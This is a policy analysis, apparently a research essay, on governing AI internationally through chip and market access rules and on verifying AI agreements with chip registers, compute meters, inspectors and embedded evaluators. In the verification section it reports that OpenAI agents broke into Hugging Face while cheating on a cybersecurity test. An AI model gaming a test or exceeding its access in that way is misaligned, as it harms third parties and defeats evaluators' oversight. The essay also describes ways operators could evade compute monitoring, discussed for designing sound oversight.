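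Weak enforcement may be a symptom of failure rather than its cause. Replacing CFCs was fairly cheap, and every country stood to gain, so governments had good reason to accept strong rules. Replacing fossil fuels looked far more expensive. Barrett notes that if negotiators had added real penalties to Kyoto, countries might have weakened their limits to avoid ever facing them. Better evidence would come from a regime that changed its enforcement while the underlying problem stayed much the same. The tanker rules of 1978 come close, but they changed what owners had to do at the same time as they gave ports the power to detain ships.

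## Could access rules change the incentives of AI states and companies?

The ozone treaty's trade ban was credible because enforcing it protected members' own industries. Several proposals for AI try to copy this arrangement by restricting access to chips, models and markets for countries that do not regulate their AI developers.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries. To qualify, a country would need laws that meet minimum international standards and a regulator able to enforce them. The standards could require licences for large training runs, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. The organisation could also monitor companies directly for countries too small to do it themselves. The scheme would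 not cover military AI.

Under the proposal, certified countries would stop importing goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. The idea comes from aviation, where a UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. China and the EU have related policies, so a country has to meet at least some of the standards if its airlines are to reach the largest markets.

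A stronger version would make enforcement a condition of certification, so a member that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk its own certificate. Governments usually prefer to let others bear the cost of punishing a violator. Here the punishment would happen by default, and governments would have to organise to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow. Membership could then fall back below the participation threshold discussed in the ozone example.

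Access rules are easier to enforce in aviation than in AI because a plane has to land where an official can ground it. A product designed with the help of an uncertified AI system may carry no trace of that system, just as customs officers could not identify circuit boards that had been washed in CFC solvent. Banning the AI services themselves looks more practical, since a government can find the customers and payments of a company that sells subscriptions.

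The training threshold would also need constant revision. Trager and colleagues gave 10²⁴ operations as an example, but Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same year, took about twenty times that many.

### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Atoms for Peace, starts with a smaller group, the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep chips and large-scale cloud computing from non-members that might undercut them. Most countries willing to accept these terms could join.

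The group's bargaining power would come from the chip supply chain. In 2024 the United States and its allies contributed more than 90 percent of the chain's value. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could produce. Belfield, who proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", notes that many steps in the chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield would use the same pressure at home, by preventing companies that refuse oversight from buying chips in bulk.

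The shared benefits would serve the same purpose as the ozone fund. They could include cheap access to models, computing capacity, training for local experts, or cash. O'Keefe warns that a country might collect chips or model weights and then leave the agreement with them. The ozone fund carried less of this risk, because a refrigerator factory that had switched to a substitute did not threaten the other members. Access to a model that runs in another member's data centre is safer to offer, because members can withdraw it. But a government that worries about being cut off will value it less for the same reason.

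No group of governments has created either organisation. Some later proposals would use the same pressure points for a more drastic purpose. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, combine export controls, limits on chip production and licences into a system that could halt the largest training runs. They explicitly do not assume that the political will exists.

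### Matching the parts

Access rules for AI can restrict what developers need or where they sell, and each approach has its own equivalent of the ozone mechanism.

| Part of the mechanism | Ozone | AI inputs | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted good | CFCs and products containing them | Advanced chips and cloud compute | Models and services sold in members' markets |
| Reward for members | Trade and money from the fund | Chips and compute | Customers and access to the best models |
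| Leakage | Production moves to non-members | Smuggling, and compute rented in third countries | Downloaded models and foreign online services |
| Substitute that helps | A chemical that does the same job with less harm | Chips that can prove how their owners use them | Models that do the same work with less risk |
| Substitute that undermines the rules | CFCs from a new plant outside the treaty | Chips made by a non-member | An unregulated model of similar ability |

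The last two rows show the main difficulty with restricting chips. The ozone treaty gave companies a reason to develop safer chemicals by making CFCs scarce. But when the United States makes its chips scarce in China, Chinese companies have a reason to develop their own, which can train the same models with the same risks. Chip controls are also export bans, so they take customers away from members' own producers, unlike the ozone treaty's import bans.

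### If a large rival stays out

The earlier ozone example had 100 identical countries, and trade with each partner was worth 0.2. Suppose 70 of them have joined and a single large rival replaces the other 30, with 30 of the 100 units of trade. If members stop trading with it, it loses 0.2 × 70, or 14, per unit. Suppose also that it would lose 20 per unit by joining, perhaps because it thinks the rules would leave it permanently behind. It then stays out, and each member loses 0.2 × 30, or 6, for as long as members enforce the ban.

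Each side loses 420 (30 × 14 and 70 × 6). Members could bring the rival in by paying it slightly more than 6 per unit, or about 180 in total. That is less than they lose from the ban, but they could also avoid that loss by dropping the ban, and few governments would want to pay a military rival.

Whether the rival joins depends on its size as well as its joining cost. If the cost were 15, a single small country facing 99 members would lose 19.8 by staying out, so it would join. The large rival would still lose only 14, because much of its trade is internal, so it would stay out.

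Domestic suppliers make the rival even harder to influence. If it can replace half of what it used to buy from members, its loss falls to 7 per unit, and the payment needed rises from 6 to 13. The members' loss stays at 6 if their exporters find no other buyers, so they still have the same reason to give up even though the pressure on the rival has weakened.

A large rival can also keep other countries out. Suppose 69 countries have joined, the rival has not, and one small country with the original joining cost of 8 is undecided. That country gets 0.2 × 69 − 8, or 5.8, if it joins, and 0.2 × 30, or 6, if it trades with the rival instead, so it stays out. If the rival were a member, the same country would get 11.8 from joining and nothing from staying out.

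The example assumes that everything a country buys is equally hard to replace. Advanced chips are much harder to replace than most goods, which works in the members' favour for now.

### American chip controls since 2025

The closest a government has come to rewarding countries with access was the American "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, which covered chips and the weights of advanced models. It divided the world into three groups and placed almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule's stated aims included giving access to destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures. The Biden administration published the rule in its last days. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

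In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to sell China the H200, then its second-best processor, in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government. Officials thought that selling China no American chips would help the Chinese company Huawei, according to Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that by the end of May 2026 the administration had approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies. Deliveries may have been lower, because Beijing was encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips.

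The policy tightened again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule formally replaced the diffusion rule. It requires a licence for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exporters also need licences to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting requirements. The rule can also cover chips that a foreign data centre already owns, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

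The rule responds to large-scale leakage. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that Chinese companies get 24 percent of their AI computing power by renting it abroad and another 22 percent from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspections are limited, with eight American officers covering the whole world last year, and they can be deceived. In one case, an officer who went to check servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse was shown dummies with stickers peeled from the real ones.

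The controls still limit China despite these leaks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including what it rents and smuggles. Legal sales may now matter as much as smuggling. If Chinese companies bought every chip the administration approved in those six months, they would get more chips than were smuggled through 2025 by Epoch's central estimate, although the two counts use different units.

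Like the ozone treaty, the new rule benefits some of the enforcing country's companies. Data centres in Malaysia that lose Chinese customers will need others, and Mint reports that American AI companies are the most likely replacements. The United States therefore has a commercial reason to keep enforcing the rule, whatever China does.

The rule has also begun to influence third countries and the companies that operate there. A day after it took effect, the Malaysian arm of Damac, a data-centre operator, gave up its deposit on a $49 million land deal. The Commerce Department says it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, but he spoke shortly before the rule appeared, so a scandal over diverted chips may better explain his announcement.

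American controls may slow China down, but they give it no reason to regulate AI. Access depends on where a company or its parent has its headquarters, so Chinese developers would not gain it by accepting safety tests, even if China required them. The ozone treaty, by contrast, was open to any country and let non-parties keep trading if they met its limits.

Frequent policy changes also make the threat less credible. Within two years, the United States published a worldwide system of controls, abandoned it, loosened restrictions on China and then tightened them elsewhere. The latest rule could also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department used to advise that providing computing power was not an export, and had asked Congress for new authority over it. A government deciding whether to build its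 own chip industry would be rash to assume that the current rules will last.

### China's own chips

China cannot yet supply itself with AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute reports that the Institute for Progress puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American production this year. CEIAS's *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) finds that Chinese production is improving but that lithography machines and memory hold it back. In the worked example, China's loss is therefore still much closer to 14 than to 7.

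Nvidia and its allies argue that controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) finds that American controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and suggests that scarcity encouraged Chinese developers to make their models more efficient. But China had prioritized self-sufficiency in chips for many years, so part of this effort would have happened anyway. There is also some doubt about how far efficiency has replaced hardware. According to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claims that DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies built their latest models with Nvidia chips that the United States bans from China.

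O'Keefe accepts that Chips for Peace would be "seriously weakened" if China built its own chip supply and did not join. The United States and its allies could offer China access in return for regulation before then, while their chips are still hard to replace, but that is also when they have the most to lose by sharing them.

### The European market and open models

The European Union has leverage over AI companies because they want its customers, and this leverage does not depend on chips. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The strictest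 duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU's AI Act resembles an import restriction, and it is more credible than an export ban because enforcing it protects Europe's own residents. Many companies may find it cheaper to apply the same safeguards everywhere, as happened with the EU's privacy law. But the Act applies to companies, not countries, so it puts no direct pressure on a government with weak rules. Developers can also withhold models from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, complaining of unpredictable regulation. A company that uses a powerful model only inside its American laboratories has not put it on the European market.

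Access rules are harder to apply to open-weight models, whose trained weights anyone can download. American models lead Chinese ones by roughly six months, according to researchers in both countries cited by Mint. Because the strongest open-weight models now come mostly from Chinese companies, this gap is a rough guide to how long members of an agreement could offer something outsiders could not get for free. Six months of better AI may be worth a great deal to a bank or an army, but it is a much smaller reward than continued access to the world's electronics markets was for South Korea. Access to chips keeps some of its value even when models are free, because a country needs many chips to run one for millions of people.

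Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions push users towards models and suppliers that nobody supervises. The paper also finds a gap in Europe's thresholds, because training on a few dozen examples can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes, using far too little computation to trigger new duties. The point about thresholds is sound, but the wider argument about restrictions is less secure. Its main evidence is smuggling and the use of prohibited AI tools at work, which shows that people evade restrictions but not that evasion cancels out the restrictions' effect.

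### Why would AI companies want rules?

DuPont supported a treaty once it expected regulation anyway and had substitutes to sell. AI developers have also asked for rules, though it is less clear what they would sell instead. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable models. The next year OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some catastrophic harms, and said such rules should be national. Anthropic, another developer, asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it.

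Milder laws have had more support. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. When New York's governor signed a similar law that December, both companies supported it and called for national legislation. Leading developers were already publishing such plans, so Downs and colleagues would probably call these laws shallow. Supporting them doesn't show that the companies would accept rules that kept a profitable model off the market.

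Companies have a legitimate reason to want common obligations. Suppose a developer needs three extra months to test a model properly. If its competitors skip the tests, it loses customers to them, but if everyone has to test, it loses much less. A national law can solve this problem among American companies, but not with foreign competitors unless it also controls who may sell in the American market. This is why DuPont cared so much about the treaty's terms for European producers.

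Critics reply that incumbents gain from regulation. A $10 million compliance cost would add 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion project but 20 percent to that of a $50 million one. Lawmakers can limit this effect with thresholds, as SB 53 does by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Belfield expects rules on frontier training to affect only a handful of companies, once or twice a year each. The people who design access rules also often have ties to the industry. Two of Trager's co-authors were at Microsoft, and O'Keefe discloses that he used to work at OpenAI.

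The charge has more force for open-weight models. Singh reports that Chinese developers fear an American ban on their open models. Such a ban would remove cheap competition for American companies that sell access to closed models. That benefit would not by itself make the ban a bad rule, since the ozone treaty also enriched the makers of substitutes, and their profits helped keep it stable. But CFC substitutes demonstrably did less damage to ozone, and charging for access to a closed model does not make it safer.

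Nvidia is more like a CFC producer with nothing else to sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against strict export controls for years. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use its software for checking the identity and location of chips, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Huang was due to appear in Congress soon afterwards over the diversion of chips to China, a scandal in which he had briefly lost his job. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Nvidia opposed a proposed law to make location checks compulsory. The threat of regulation seems to have moved Nvidia to act, as it moved DuPont, but Nvidia adopted measures that it controls itself.

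### Could rules produce safer substitutes?

Dugoua found that the Montreal Protocol increased research on CFC substitutes. There is no comparable estimate of how regulation affects AI safety research. Researchers may eventually be able to produce one by comparing research on practices that the EU's AI Act requires, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, with similar research on practices it doesn't require.

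Access rules could plausibly change companies' incentives if they made safety a condition of sale. O'Keefe suggests that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and that clear rules should decide whether and how they may release the ones that fail. A company whose model could help someone make a pathogen would then earn nothing from it until the model had reliable safeguards. Today the same company can release the model with weak safeguards and improve them later. A binding rule would most increase research that customers don't already pay for, such as protecting model weights from theft by foreign governments. It would have less effect on work that also makes a model more useful, because companies already have a reason to do it.

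But CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's business. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the regulated product is almost the whole business, so they could accept a rule about how they build models far more easily than a phase-out. The harm is also harder to separate from the product. Refrigerators never needed chlorine, but an AI system that can find software flaws for the owner to repair can also find them for an attacker.

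Regulators would also have trouble recognising a successful substitute. Chemists could measure how much ozone a molecule destroys, and companies could not improve the result by studying the test. O'Keefe notes that current methods of controlling AI behaviour depend on people being able to judge it, and that judging it becomes harder as the behaviour grows more complicated. Companies might therefore invest in passing tests that turn out to measure the wrong thing. Users without a good alternative would probably also win exemptions, as they did during the methyl bromide phase-out. The American rule of November 2026 already exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social networks run on advanced chips.

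Military AI is the hardest case for this approach. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The United States could renounce biological weapons partly because it kept its nuclear ones. A government that expects AI to decide future wars has no such substitute, and losing access to foreign chips would probably make it more determined to produce its own.

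## Could the capacity to verify AI rules be built in time?

Access to chips and markets can reward governments for following AI rules only if somebody can tell who is following them. Nuclear inspectors had to learn to check both that a state's declarations were correct and that it had left nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the AI problem in the same way. Some checks would test what a developer declares, for example that it trained a model as described and that the model passed the required tests. Others would look for undeclared work, in known data centres or unreported ones.

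An agreement would raise at least four practical questions. Inspectors could answer none of them fully today.

| Question | What inspectors could use now or soon | What needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Sales records, trade data, site visits, timed signals | Location checks that work against an owner who tampers with the chip |
| How much compute did a training run use? | The developer's own figures, cloud billing records | Tamper-resistant meters, ways to replay parts of a run |
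| What is a data centre doing? | Power readings, site visits, software that recognises training | Sensors and network monitors that work against a dishonest operator |
| Did the developer test the model as promised? | Documents, interviews, outside evaluators | Results that a rival can trust without seeing the model |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from deployable now to speculative. It finds that a regulator overseeing companies in its own country can already use much of what it needs, such as cloud providers' records, but the meters and proofs that would matter most to a treaty exist only as designs or early research. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

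### Locating chips and measuring their work

A chip register would give every advanced chip an identity number and track it from the factory to the scrapyard. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features smaller than 14 nanometres, so officials could start the register at a few sites. It would work less well for chips already sold, including those smuggled into China.

A server can also check where a chip is by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer that takes 10 milliseconds there and back must come from within 1,500 km. A chip in Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, some 2,600 km away. The owner can delay an answer but can't speed it up, so the method can confirm that a chip is near a server but not that it is far away. Ansari cites an estimate that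 a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

Measuring how much work a chip has done is harder. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters were meant for debugging, and anyone who controls the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari cites Aarne and colleagues' estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread.

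Trust may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can examine the whole structure of a finished cutting-edge chip without destroying it. China would therefore have to trust that the meter on an American chip was not also a spying device, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one.

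For this reason Harack and colleagues prefer devices outside the chip, such as monitors on the network that connects the chips. Older factories can make these, so rival governments could build or test them together. One version would work like this:

1. As chips exchange data, the monitor turns the traffic into short strings called cryptographic commitments. A string reveals nothing about the data, but the developer can't later substitute different data without breaking the match.
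2. The developer later takes the real code and data to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the material matches the strings, check it against the rules and release only the result.

Harack and colleagues think focused work could produce and install such off-chip devices in as little as several months. But they say the difficulty, cost and time of using the network scheme at scale are unknown, so the estimate is best read as a lower limit.

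Inspectors could also replay parts of a training run to see whether they get the declared result, but spot checks mainly catch large violations. Suppose a run has 1,000 recorded segments and the developer has falsified ten. Inspectors who replay 50 at random have about a 40 percent chance of finding a false one. To raise the chance to 97 percent, they would need to replay 300, nearly a third of the run.

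Power readings are cheaper but cruder. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, which would be 0.15 percent of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre. Larger runs stand out more, but power readings alone can't distinguish them from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published figures for false alarms. Software that also monitors network and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but the operators were not trying to hide anything.

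### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Until better verification devices exist, governments could send inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more access, such as visits to data centres, can often replace technology that isn't ready. Ansari also rates physical inspection as deployable now. But inspections replace some of the engineering difficulty with a political one, because a government that fears spies may find an inspector in the building harder to accept than a sealed monitor.

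Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features built into chips, and two use network monitors and sensors outside the chips. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

The chance that an insider will report a violation depends heavily on how many people have to keep it secret. If 200 people are involved and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. If a government needs only 20 people and selects them carefully, so that each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting, the figure falls to about 10 percent. These calculations assume that people decide independently, but fear or loyalty tends to affect a whole group. AI may also make insider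 reporting less likely over time, because a developer whose systems do more of the research needs fewer people who know what is going on.

### How close is the nuclear comparison?

Inspectors could count chips more easily than they can weigh plutonium in a reprocessing plant, because chips are separate objects, like the fuel assemblies of a power reactor. Accounting for their computation is more like accounting for loose material. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. In 30 days they can perform about 10²⁶. If inspectors can measure this only to within 5 percent, the operator could hide about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month. Over four months, that would equal Belfield's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4.

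Inspectors would have to catch a violation of AI rules during training, whereas nuclear inspectors can often still detect one later. Missing plutonium still exists somewhere, and the dust from handling it can expose a nuclear programme years afterwards. Computation leaves no such trace unless the machine keeps a record. The trained model remains, but people can copy it without using up the original. Frontier models can take up terabytes, which makes theft over a network somewhat easier to notice, but no inspector could establish how many copies exist. Adapting a model to a new purpose also typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training.

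Developers can also split up the work of training. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, a developer could have disguised BLOOM's training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. These models are small compared with frontier models, and it is unclear whether distributed training can keep pace with the frontier.

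The two main studies treat this possibility differently. Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres too. If that assumption is right, inspection will cost far more than an estimate based on today's largest data centres.

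Perhaps the largest difference between nuclear and AI inspection is the skill an inspector needs. An inspector can measure uranium without being able to design a bomb, but someone who checks a developer's safety tests has to judge whether they would have revealed a dangerous ability, and few people outside the leading companies have that experience.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site and so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote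 that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A nuclear inspector can calibrate scales against a known weight, but nobody has an equivalent standard for an AI system that reviews the behaviour of other AI systems.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month, leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

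Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses an unreleased model internally. Others depend on the company's monitoring, which a test of the model cannot examine. The argument resembles the case for inspecting more than declared nuclear fuel. Apollo Research has an interest in the argument because it offers embedded evaluations.

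A review of a company's safety case used to depend on what the company handed over. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a February 2026 Anthropic report. It drew on five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic has since gone much further. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, now have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public. Anthropic's other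 evaluators have more limited rights so far, and those in its lowest tier need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.
- **METR** will carry out two assessments, of alignment (whether models do what their developers intend) and of monitoring. Both concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.
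- **Transluce** has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but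 concludes that OpenAI has not kept its September pledge, a conclusion that seems right on the published terms.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that the group can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that may matter as much as any single kind of access. The IAEA's annual statement is useful partly because it gives different conclusions for states that grant different access. An evaluator can do something similar if it is allowed to describe what it could not examine.

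The companies still choose their evaluators. A state under safeguards can object to an individual inspector, but it can't hire a different agency. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

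Money may be a smaller problem than independence, at least for METR, the best-known evaluator. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than a third of what the IAEA spends on verification in a year, although the commitments may cover several years. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but the incidents give some support to companies that worry about leaks.

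Staff also have to feel free to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, that fear would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing.

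### Inspection and audit by law

Apart from their contracts with evaluators, nothing obliges Anthropic and OpenAI to continue these programmes. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can test models whether or not a company volunteers them. If a company's documents leave doubts, the Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests, and it can demand access to a model through its programming interface or source code. In the United States, an Illinois law will require audits from 2028.

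Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, a commentary by tomsmilton, reports that the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing. This suggests that a government with skilled testers can get access without a law requiring it. Governments elsewhere had no such access, which shows how much they depend on the company's choice.

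### Would a rival government believe the results?

Checks on companies take place inside a legal system, where employees can resign and go to a newspaper, courts can order the release of documents, and a company that lies to a regulator risks punishment. None of this would reassure a foreign government that suspects the developer and its regulator of working together. Chinese officials have little reason to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company, and American officials would be no more likely to trust a Chinese equivalent.

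Verification between states has to work even when the government being checked controls the building, the staff and perhaps the design of the chips. Ansari argues that this is possible without tamper-proof hardware. A national laboratory might be able to alter an individual chip with specialised equipment, but altering thousands one by one would be impractical. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw added at the factory to every chip in a production run. Safeguards against later tampering would have the same aim as an IAEA seal, which a government can break, but not without leaving evidence.

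Harack and colleagues judge how well governments could verify different AI agreements now and after five years of serious effort. They think governments could already verify agreements to pool resources, as well as agreements to share chips or knowledge of AI risks if the giver can tolerate the danger of misuse. They judge that governments can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after the five years. For AI-enabled weapons, the possibilities improve only from "very limited" to "limited", since few armies would let a rival examine the software in their drones.

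The more hopeful of these judgements deserve some caution because the published estimates come from overlapping groups of experts. Miles Brundage worked on both of the main 2025 studies, and Onni Aarne, whose estimate Ansari uses for chip development, is also one of Harack's co-authors. Baker and colleagues also expect violators to be able to get round the technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and Harack and colleagues say that nothing will happen without political will.

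### Is there enough time?

The IAEA took 40 years to get from its Statute to the Additional Protocol, which gave it the right to look for undeclared nuclear work. Political reluctance explains most of the delay, since the agency's members approved the protocol only six years after learning of Iraq's programme. At the same 40-year pace, an AI agency founded in 2027 would gain a comparable right in 2067, but the nuclear record is better evidence of how long governments may wait than of how long the technical work must take.

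AI is changing much faster than nuclear technology did. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and faster from 2024. Ansari cites a finding that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that growth continued for the five years in Harack's estimate, the largest training runs would grow about a thousandfold, and a compute threshold set in the first year would cover far more models by the fifth.

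Forecasts of when the most dangerous systems will arrive vary widely. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that developers could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047, that machines would outperform humans at every task.

If serious work started at the beginning of 2027, secure meters inside chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and 2035. Monitors outside the chips might be ready a few years sooner. If the earliest forecasts of AI development are right, only tools that already work, such as site visits, interviews and existing records, could help. The slower forecasts leave time for every design. Since nobody knows which forecast to believe, it makes sense to set up the human checks now and fund the hardware as well, because waiting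 to see how fast AI develops would use up the time needed to build it.

Ansari adds another deadline, because governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones. Ansari guesses that this concentration will last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. These dates are much less certain than the engineering estimates because they depend on Chinese industrial policy and progress in spreading training across many sites.

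Old chips would remain a problem even after every factory had switched to making chips with meters. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled each year, chips without meters would make up only about 6 percent of the total four years after the switch, assuming all of them still worked. But they would include every chip that existed at the time of the switch, so they could still train models as large as that year's, and better methods would probably make the models more capable. Governments would need to register these chips, fit monitors around them or buy them back.

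### What can governments prepare before a treaty?

Seismologists worked on the test-ban network for twenty years before governments signed the treaty. AI researchers may have much less time, but they too could test methods before anyone agrees on rules. Baker and colleagues call for voluntary pilot programmes for companies, and for contests in which outsiders try to defeat each design. Inspectors could also practise at an American or British data centre if its operator were willing, as IAEA inspectors did at reactors in both countries.

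Evaluators inside AI companies are already building part of the capacity to verify AI rules, though their reports wouldn't satisfy a rival state. They are learning which records reveal a problem and how much they can publish without exposing secrets. They are also training people who could later staff a public inspectorate, if governments can match what the companies pay.

Countries that don't trust each other could begin with the neutral data centre. They could test whether both sides can inspect the building, secure it and accept the results it produces, without having to agree on any limits to AI. Experience from such a project would be much better evidence than the current estimates. The United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board has produced a brief on verifying frontier AI, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*.

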